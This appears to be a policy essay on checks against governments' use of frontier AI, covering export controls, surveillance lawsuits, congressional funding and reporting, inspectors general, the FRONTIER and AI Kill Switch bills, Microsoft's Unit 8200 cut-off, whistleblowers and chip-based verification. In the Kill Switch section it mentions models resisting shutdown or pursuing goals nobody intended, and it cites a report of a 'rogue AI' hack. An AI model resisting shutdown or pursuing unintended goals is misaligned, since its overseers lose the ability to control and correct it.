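In June, the department first relaxed the controls on Mythos 5 only for American organisations, as Euronews' *Anthropic cleared to restore Mythos 5 access to certain US organisations* (2026) reported. Foreign customers had to wait a few days longer, until the department lifted the controls completely.

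European officials had long worried about an American "kill switch" for technology they depend on. Nolan (2026), in *The shutdown of Anthropic’s Mythos model sparks a global scramble*, says Washington had effectively used one for the first time. The French AI and Digital Council's *Dependence Day?* (2026) called the cut-off another step towards normalising such interruptions, and proposed greater European autonomy. The disruption was short, but a ministry that plans to defend its networks with an American model now has to plan for suddenly losing access to it.

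China proposed its own controls on 16 October. The draft covers 23 AI technologies, including some involving models, agents and computing clusters, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). Companies would need permission to deploy a restricted model overseas, but foreigners could still use it through a website, an app or a programming interface. China's commerce ministry said that most AI technology would remain freely exportable and that one aim was to prevent misuse. Until the final list takes effect, companies must register exports of the listed technologies in advance, according to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026).

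The distinction between deployment and online access matters a great deal to foreign security agencies because few would send secret files to a model running in China. They would want a copy on their own computers, which the draft controls if the model is restricted. The draft exempts technology that is already public, so Beijing would not try to recall models such as Kimi K3. But it also offers simplified licensing for open-source exports, which suggests that some new open-weight releases would need a licence. If Beijing were strict about granting licences, governments that count on the next free Chinese model might be unable to get it.

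### How long a restriction lasts

Sceptics say that withholding a model only delays access to its capabilities, because an open-weight model will soon match them. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, estimated in October 2025 that the best open-weight models had trailed the best models overall by about three months on average. In January 2026 it estimated that Chinese models had trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023. The figures differ partly because the first includes American open-weight models.

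Both are averages from before Mythos, based on general tests of ability. A model can match a rival at ordinary coding and still be much worse at finding obscure flaws in an operating system. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) gives a more relevant forecast. On 2 June, the company expected many other developers to have models of Mythos's class within 6 to 12 months (December 2026 to June 2027) and warned that they could release them without safeguards against misuse. The forecast covers competitors in general, and open-weight versions could come later. Anthropic also had an interest in persuading partners to act quickly.

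The sceptics are therefore probably right that the restriction will not last. A state that Anthropic refuses today may have to wait only a few months to a year for a comparable model. Whether that delay is useful depends on what others do in the meantime.

Each month of delay before a hostile state obtains a model makes that model less dangerous for hacking, because defenders can use the time to fix software. Anthropic's partners found more than 10,000 serious flaws in about two months, faster than anyone could repair them. If the software's owners fixed 1,000 a month, a hostile state that got an equally good model after three months could still find 7,000 of those flaws open, but after ten months it would find none. The real decline would be less steady, because many users install repairs late and each published repair shows attackers where the flaw was.

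Delaying an agency's access to a model does much less to protect people from surveillance, because location records that a broker has already sold can't be patched like software. An agency that buys the data this year can store it until a better model arrives, then search it as thoroughly as if it had owned the model from the start. The people in the data would gain from the delay only if a legislature used the time to restrict the purchases or require the agency to delete what it holds.

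Restrictions also delay access for defenders who are not on the list. ENISA waited three months, half the shortest lag that Anthropic expected, and European networks were exposed to the same flaws during that time.

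## What could enforce limits on exempt actors

A ministry with a capable model and an exemption from the AI statutes still faces checks from judges, legislators, auditors, suppliers and its own staff. Some checks do little to protect the people on whom an agency uses a model. Suppliers sue to protect their own interests, a developer can monitor a government customer only if the customer agrees, and evaluators inside AI companies check those companies rather than the agencies using their models.

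### Lawsuits by the people affected

Someone harmed by an agency can sue it without permission from the executive or a majority in Congress. But to have standing in an American court, the person must first show an actual or imminent injury, which is hard when surveillance is secret. In *Clapper v. Amnesty International USA* (2013), lawyers, journalists and human rights groups challenged section 702, the law on surveillance of foreigners abroad, because they regularly spoke to people the government was likely to target. Some had started travelling to hold those conversations in person. The Supreme Court held by five votes to four that they lacked standing, because they could not show that interception of their own calls was "certainly impending".

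The government had assured the Court that it would notify anyone it prosecuted with evidence from the programme, so that they could challenge it. But the Justice Department did not start doing this until October 2013, eight months after the ruling. AI makes the problem worse. If a model searches purchased location data and flags someone for questioning at an airport, that person will probably never learn that a model was involved.

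A person who can prove an injury may then face the state secrets privilege, which lets the government withhold evidence that would endanger national security. The leading case is *United States v. Reynolds* (1953). A bomber crashed in Georgia in 1948 while testing secret equipment, and the widows of three civilian engineers asked for the accident report. The air force refused, and the Supreme Court upheld the refusal without any judge reading the report. About half a century later, one engineer's daughter found a declassified copy. It described missing heat shields and other failings, and revealed little about the secret equipment. In an AI case, the government could claim the privilege over the prompts, the model's error rate and even which model it used.

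Affected people sometimes win in court. In May 2015 a federal appeals court held that the NSA's bulk collection of phone records was unlawful, and within weeks Congress passed a law to end it. The American Civil Liberties Union had standing to sue because Edward Snowden had leaked a court order covering its phone company. The ruling came almost two years after the leak, when the programme was more than a decade old.

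Foreigners injured by a strike have even less chance in court, because the main statute for suing the government over injuries excludes claims that arise abroad and claims from wartime combat.

### Conditions on money

Congress can refuse to fund a programme and so stop it before it harms anyone. In 2003 it cut off funding for Total Information Awareness, a Pentagon research programme meant to search government and commercial databases for signs of terrorism, less than a year after the public learned of it. But the law made an exception for some tools used against foreigners and described them in a classified annex. Journalists later reported that parts of the research had continued under the NSA.

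A milder condition withholds money until an official does what Congress requires. The defence act for 2026 held back a quarter of the travel budget for Hegseth's office until he gave Congress unedited video of strikes on suspected drug boats. Congress could use the same method to get the Pentagon's legal opinions on AI surveillance, or its test results for a targeting model. The president can veto such a law, but vetoing a defence bill over one condition would also block everything else in it.

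### Reporting duties and this year's defence bill

Congress already receives some reports on military AI. In *The NDAA*, Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold (2026) describe how Congress has added duties year by year. The Pentagon must brief the defence committees within 30 days of changing its autonomous weapons directive, and until 2029 it must report annually on the lethal autonomous weapons it approves and deploys. It must also send notices of waivers, but these need not cover the extension of a waiver beyond its expected date.

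The duties for AI models in general take effect more slowly and have larger gaps. The Pentagon has until June 2027 to write a standard method for assessing its models, and until January 2028 to assess its major systems. A system counts as "major" only if at least 500 people in the department use it each year. Basumallik and colleagues point out that the Pentagon may give its most powerful systems to only a few users. The threshold could therefore exclude a model that helps twenty officers choose targets but include a popular writing assistant.

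Intelligence agencies have a similar duty. Tech Policy Press' *The Good, Bad, and Really Weird AI Provisions* describes a section of a recent defence act that requires the heads of these agencies to track whether their AI is safe, fair and lawful. The duty is useful, but it leaves each agency to assess its own conduct.

The Senate committee's version of the 2027 defence bill would go further than existing law. Besides banning AI nuclear launches, it would require a way to take manual control of an autonomous weapon and a central record of failures and near misses. The Arms Control Association notes that the Pentagon's operational test office would check whether the weapons work against realistic enemies, though the Pentagon's budget request would cut that office's funding by two-thirds. The House committee's version would give the Pentagon a year to update its policy and leave it more discretion.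 Neither version settles what would happen to the existing power to waive the review.

*Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization* (Cooper and Burke, 2026) reports that the full House had passed its bill by mid-October. A later text, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026), is dated 8 December and includes a separate division on intelligence. The weapons provisions described here come from the June committee versions, which negotiators could change or drop.

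Several senators have proposed stricter laws that would bind the Pentagon directly. Adam Schiff's bill would give a human commander the final say over an autonomous weapon's actions and require detailed records of how the military selected targets (Gizmodo's *Democrats Want a Military AI Restriction Law Following Anthropic’s Pentagon Fallout*). Kirsten Gillibrand's would bar the Pentagon from using AI for domestic surveillance of Americans (NOTUS's *Lawmakers Move to Draw Red Lines Around the Pentagon’s Use of AI*). Elissa Slotkin's AI Guardrails Act has a large exception. According to an unofficial summary, the defense secretary could waive its restrictions and field autonomous lethal weapons for up to a year, then renew the waiver (congress.wiki's *AI Guardrails Act of 2026*, 2026). Congress would get prompt notice, but it would probably have to pass another law to stop the weapon.

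### Inspectors general and auditors

An inspector general works inside a department, can see classified records and can usually open an investigation without permission. In December 2025 the Pentagon's inspector general found that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had broken department rules by sending details of planned strikes in Yemen from his personal phone. The inquiry took about eight months, and Hegseth declined an interview and kept his job. The office was able to investigate the head of its own department, but the case gives no evidence that it could change his behaviour.

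The Pentagon's inspector general also has less freedom than most inspectors general. The head of the department may block an inquiry that needs operational plans or certain intelligence, if he decides that national security requires it. Congress must be told, but the law does not let it overrule him. A frontier model that proposes targets would work with this kind of information.

In January 2025 the president dismissed about 17 inspectors general, including the Pentagon's, without giving Congress the 30 days' notice that the law requires. A judge later found the dismissals unlawful but did not reinstate them. Their successors will presumably be more hesitant to start inquiries that could embarrass the government.

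The Government Accountability Office works for Congress, so a department head can't dismiss its auditors. Its report on the Pentagon's understaffed responsible AI office shows that it can find problems before they hurt anyone. But it can only recommend changes, and it has often had trouble getting information from intelligence agencies.

### The privacy board

The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board reviews counterterrorism programmes and has access to classified material. In January 2014 it concluded that the NSA's phone records programme had no adequate legal basis, and it found no case in which the programme had made a concrete difference to a terrorism investigation. The board can't order an agency to stop, but those findings helped persuade Congress to act the following year.

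The board has five seats and needs three members for a quorum. In January 2025 the president removed its three Democratic members, which left one. Without a quorum, the board can't open new reviews or issue reports in its own name, so the president disabled it without changing the law. Even with all five members, it would have no clear authority over an AI programme aimed at protesters or migrants unless the agency justified the programme as counterterrorism.

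### The FRONTIER Act

Members of the U.S. House of Representatives introduced two bills on dangerous models on 23 July. One of them, the *FRONTIER Act* (2026), would require large developers to publish a plan for catastrophic risks, follow it and pay for an annual independent audit. The largest developers, with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years, would also need a government-licensed organisation to assess them at least every six months. These assessments would cover models that a company uses only internally.

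The commerce secretary could suspend the development, release or internal use of a model that presented an "imminent catastrophic risk", meaning a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage. The first order would be provisional and could last up to 45 days. A final order would need written findings and would lapse after 90 days unless the secretary renewed it. Violations could cost $10 million a day, and deliberate ones could lead to prison.

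None of this would restrain an agency that uses a model. The bill excludes "lawful activity of the Federal Government" from its definition of catastrophic risk, as California's SB 53 does. A developer that supplied a model confidentially for national security reasons could also delay its public report on that model if it sent the report to the Commerce Department.

The FRONTIER Act would, however, bind the executive when it restricts a developer. Its emergency orders would be the only way for any official, including the president, to limit a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. An action that bypassed this procedure would be unenforceable, and the developer could sue. But the Commerce Department could argue that the procedure didn't apply if it gave a different reason for restricting a model, such as protecting American technology from foreigners.

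The procedure would also leave short restrictions largely unreviewed. Courts could hear constitutional claims against a provisional order, but other challenges would have to wait for a final one. The June controls on Anthropic's models lasted 18 days, so a similar provisional order could end before anyone could challenge it on non-constitutional grounds. Congress would still receive a copy of the order and the reasons for it within three days.

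### The AI Kill Switch Act

The *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), a U.S. House bill from a Democrat and a Republican, would require large developers to be able to shut down their models. It would cover companies that earn at least $500 million a year from models whose computing power cost over $100 million. The secretary of homeland security could order a shutdown or a milder step, and a company that disobeyed could be fined up to $20 million a day. The company could ask for reconsideration within 48 hours and go to a federal appeals court, but the order would stay in force while the secretary reconsidered it.

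In *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (Office of Congressman Lieu, 2026), the bill's sponsors describe a power over systems that "can cause catastrophic harm". The bill's text is narrower, because the secretary must first determine that an incident has occurred. The listed incidents include a model resisting shutdown or pursuing a goal that neither its developer nor its operator intended. An agency that deliberately used a model for illegal surveillance would not trigger this loss-of-control provision, because the model would be doing what its operator intended.

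The bill might still affect agencies, because a developer would need the technical ability to suspend any account that it or the secretary identified as likely to break the law or the terms of service. The bill has no express military exemption and would conflict with Memorandum 11's rule against shutdowns by suppliers. A statute would override the memorandum, so the Pentagon would have good reason to seek an exemption before the bill passed.

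The Next Web's *A rogue AI hacked Hugging Face. Now Congress wants a kill switch* points out that the shutdown orders would come from the administration. The secretary would act through the federal cybersecurity agency, whose staff the administration has cut. In June the Brennan Center reported that the agency had not had a Senate-confirmed head since the president took office and that the White House wanted to cut its budget by another $700 million. The agency might struggle to verify a shutdown at a company with far more engineers.

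### Anthropic's draft bill

In June, Anthropic said in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that transparency laws were no longer enough. It wanted governments to be able to block dangerous releases, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic wants governments to have the power to block dangerous AI deployments*. In October, Politico published a confidential bill that Anthropic was circulating in Congress. Under the bill, the government could block a model only by proving an imminent catastrophic risk in court, and outside evaluators would not need a licence, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026).

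Safety advocates called the draft weaker than the main bill before Congress. It would probably be slower in an emergency, but a judge would examine the evidence before the government acted, which would help protect a company from a president who wants to punish it. The draft would also override some state laws. Anthropic said it would rewrite this wording, which it called "not precise enough". As reported, the draft constrains the government's power to block models but does not address how agencies use them.

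The two House bills will expire when this Congress ends on 3 January 2027 unless it passes them first. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) lists that bill as still in committee. Supporters can reintroduce both bills, but none of the three proposals would have resolved the dispute over Anthropic's two limits.

### Microsoft and Unit 8200

A supplier can act without waiting for a legislature. On 6 August 2025 the Guardian, +972 Magazine and the Hebrew outlet Local Call reported that Israel's Unit 8200 had been storing recordings of millions of Palestinians' phone calls on Microsoft's cloud servers in Europe since 2022. They relied on leaked Microsoft documents and on sources in the company and Israeli intelligence.

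Microsoft had reviewed its work for the Israeli military a few months earlier and said it found no evidence that its products had been used to harm people in Gaza. It acknowledged that it could not see what customers did on their own servers. After the August report, it hired outside lawyers for a second review. The lawyers did not read the customer's files, but Microsoft's business records supported parts of the report, including the customer's use of AI services and of storage in the Netherlands.

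On 25 September Microsoft disabled certain cloud storage and AI services for a unit of the Israeli defence ministry. It kept its other contracts with the ministry, including for cybersecurity. The cut-off came seven weeks after the report, much faster than any of the surveillance lawsuits, but about three years after the storage began.

According to the Guardian, Unit 8200 moved the data out of the Netherlands within days of the first report and planned to transfer it to Amazon's cloud. So although Microsoft ended its own involvement, it probably did not stop the surveillance.

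The case also shows how much a supplier depends on information from others. Unlike Anthropic, which could not disable Claude on the Pentagon's network at will, Microsoft could disable its service at any time, but it did so only after journalists told it where to look.

### Whistleblowers and other employees

American law protects some of the people who might reveal misuse, mainly when they report it through official channels. A defence contractor may not punish an employee for telling an inspector general or a member of Congress about a violation of law connected with the contract. This protection does not cover disclosures about the work of intelligence agencies. It is also unclear whether the protection covers "other transaction" agreements, such as the Pentagon's 2025 deals with AI developers.

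Intelligence agency staff have a separate system, which lets them take an "urgent concern" to Congress through their inspector general. The law prohibits retaliation against them, but they generally can't sue, so they depend largely on executive branch officials to enforce that prohibition. Neither group is protected for giving classified information to a newspaper, which can lead to prosecution under the Espionage Act.

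California's SB 53 protects developers' employees who manage serious safety risks if they report a catastrophic danger or a breach of the act. It offers little to an engineer worried about a Pentagon programme that government lawyers have approved, because it excludes lawful federal activity. An earlier House discussion draft would have gone further by protecting employees and contractors who reported any violation of federal law related to developing or operating AI (DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act*). The FRONTIER Act has no such section, but Schiff's bill on military AI would protect whistleblowers.

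Snowden's disclosures led to a court ruling and a new statute, but he lives in Russia and still faces charges in the United States. Some leaks may happen despite an agency's efforts to prevent them, but the public can't rely on someone being willing to face exile and prosecution.

Employees can also put pressure on their company without revealing secrets. Microsoft's staff had protested about its Israeli contracts for more than a year before the cut-off. In August 2025 a group that included two employees occupied the office of the company's president, Brad Smith, and Microsoft fired both employees. The protests probably made the newspaper report harder for Microsoft to ignore. Such pressure works on a company that needs scarce engineers, but not on a ministry that builds its own model.

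### Pressure from allied governments

An ally can refuse to supply something the agency needs. In November 2025 CNN reported that Britain had stopped sharing some intelligence on suspected drug boats in the Caribbean because it considered the American strikes on them illegal. Britain kept itself out of the strikes, much as Microsoft did with the phone recordings, but the United States had other sources of intelligence and the strikes continued.

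Europe had more success when it controlled something harder to replace, Europeans' personal data. In July 2020 the EU Court of Justice struck down an arrangement for sending that data to the United States, partly because Europeans had no adequate remedy against American surveillance. Thousands of companies relied on such transfers. In October 2022 President Biden ordered intelligence agencies to limit their collection to what was necessary and proportionate, and created a body to review Europeans' complaints. European governments might use similar leverage over AI surveillance, but these changes took more than two years and rest on an order that a president can revoke.

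### International verification

Treaties on AI would need a way to check that countries complied. Yonadav Shavit (2023), in *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?*, proposed one for large training runs. Specialised chips would occasionally save a snapshot of the model they were training, and the developer would keep records of how it trained the model. Inspectors could then check whether the snapshots matched the records, and track sales of the chips so that a country couldn't hide a large number of them.

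Monitoring chips could reveal that a state had trained a prohibited model. It would reveal much less about how the state used a permitted one, since a model that translates intercepted calls may use the same chips as one that translates hospital letters. To check for a banned use, inspectors would need access to the prompts or the weapon's software, which few armies would give them.

Nuclear inspections are a partly encouraging precedent, because states have let foreign inspectors into sensitive sites for decades. But North Korea expelled inspectors in 2002 and tested a bomb in 2006, and the five recognised nuclear powers accept inspections mostly at civilian sites. An AI treaty with the same exception would leave out most of the actors discussed here.

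### Timing and consent

| Option | Who can start it | Whom it reaches | When it acts | Has it worked? | Does it need the restrained actor's consent? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lawsuit by an affected person | Someone who can show an injury | Agencies and companies | After harm, often years later | Yes, against phone records collection, after a leak | No, but an agency can withhold evidence |
| Funding ban or condition | Congress | Agencies | Before or after harm, within months | Partly, against Total Information Awareness | No, though the president can veto it |
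| Reporting duty | Congress | Agencies | Before or after harm, within weeks or years | Little public evidence on AI | In practice, since the agency writes the report |
| Inspector general | The inspector | Its own department | Usually after harm, within months | It has exposed misconduct but can't punish it | Partly, since the Pentagon head can block some inquiries |
| Government Accountability Office | Congress or the auditors | Most agencies | Before or after harm, within months | It has found gaps in the Pentagon's AI oversight | Partly, since it needs the agency's records |
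| Privacy board | Its members | Counterterrorism programmes | Usually after harm, within months | Yes, its 2014 report influenced Congress | Partly, since a president can remove its members |
| FRONTIER Act order | Commerce secretary | Developers | Before harm, as soon as the developer receives it | Not yet law | No, but it does not restrain agencies' use |
| AI Kill Switch Act order | Homeland security secretary | Large developers | After an incident, as soon as practicable | Not yet law | No, but it does not restrain agencies' use |
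| Block under Anthropic's draft | The government, through a court | Developers | Before harm, once a court agrees | Only a draft | No, but it does not restrain agencies' use |
| Withdrawal by a supplier | The supplier | Its customers | Usually after harm, within days or weeks | Microsoft stopped its own role, but probably not the surveillance | No, if the supplier runs the service |
| Whistleblower | One employee | Any agency or company | Usually after harm, with results in weeks or years | Yes, in Snowden's case | No |
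| Employee pressure | A company's staff | Their employer | Before or after harm, within days or years | It has changed some companies' contracts | Yes, the company must give way |
| Allied government | Another state | Agencies that need its help | Before or after harm, within months or years | Yes, on data transfers | Yes, unless the ally can withhold something essential |
| International inspection | States, by treaty | States that join | Before harm, after years of negotiation | Untested for frontier models | Yes |

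Late enforcement matters more for some harms than for others. A court that stops a surveillance programme in its third year still prevents further surveillance, and can order the agency to delete what it collected. But nobody can reverse a strike on the wrong building, so the useful checks on weapons are those that come before use, such as testing and a funding ban.

Of the checks in the table that can stop an agency before it does harm, a funding ban is the strongest, but it works best against programmes with their own budget. Congress was able to find Total Information Awareness in the Pentagon's accounts and refuse to pay for it. An agency that already has a frontier model and a store of purchased data can start a new kind of search with a few typed instructions, at a cost too small to appear in any budget. To stop such searches, Congress would have to prohibit them directly and give someone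 outside the agency access to the logs.
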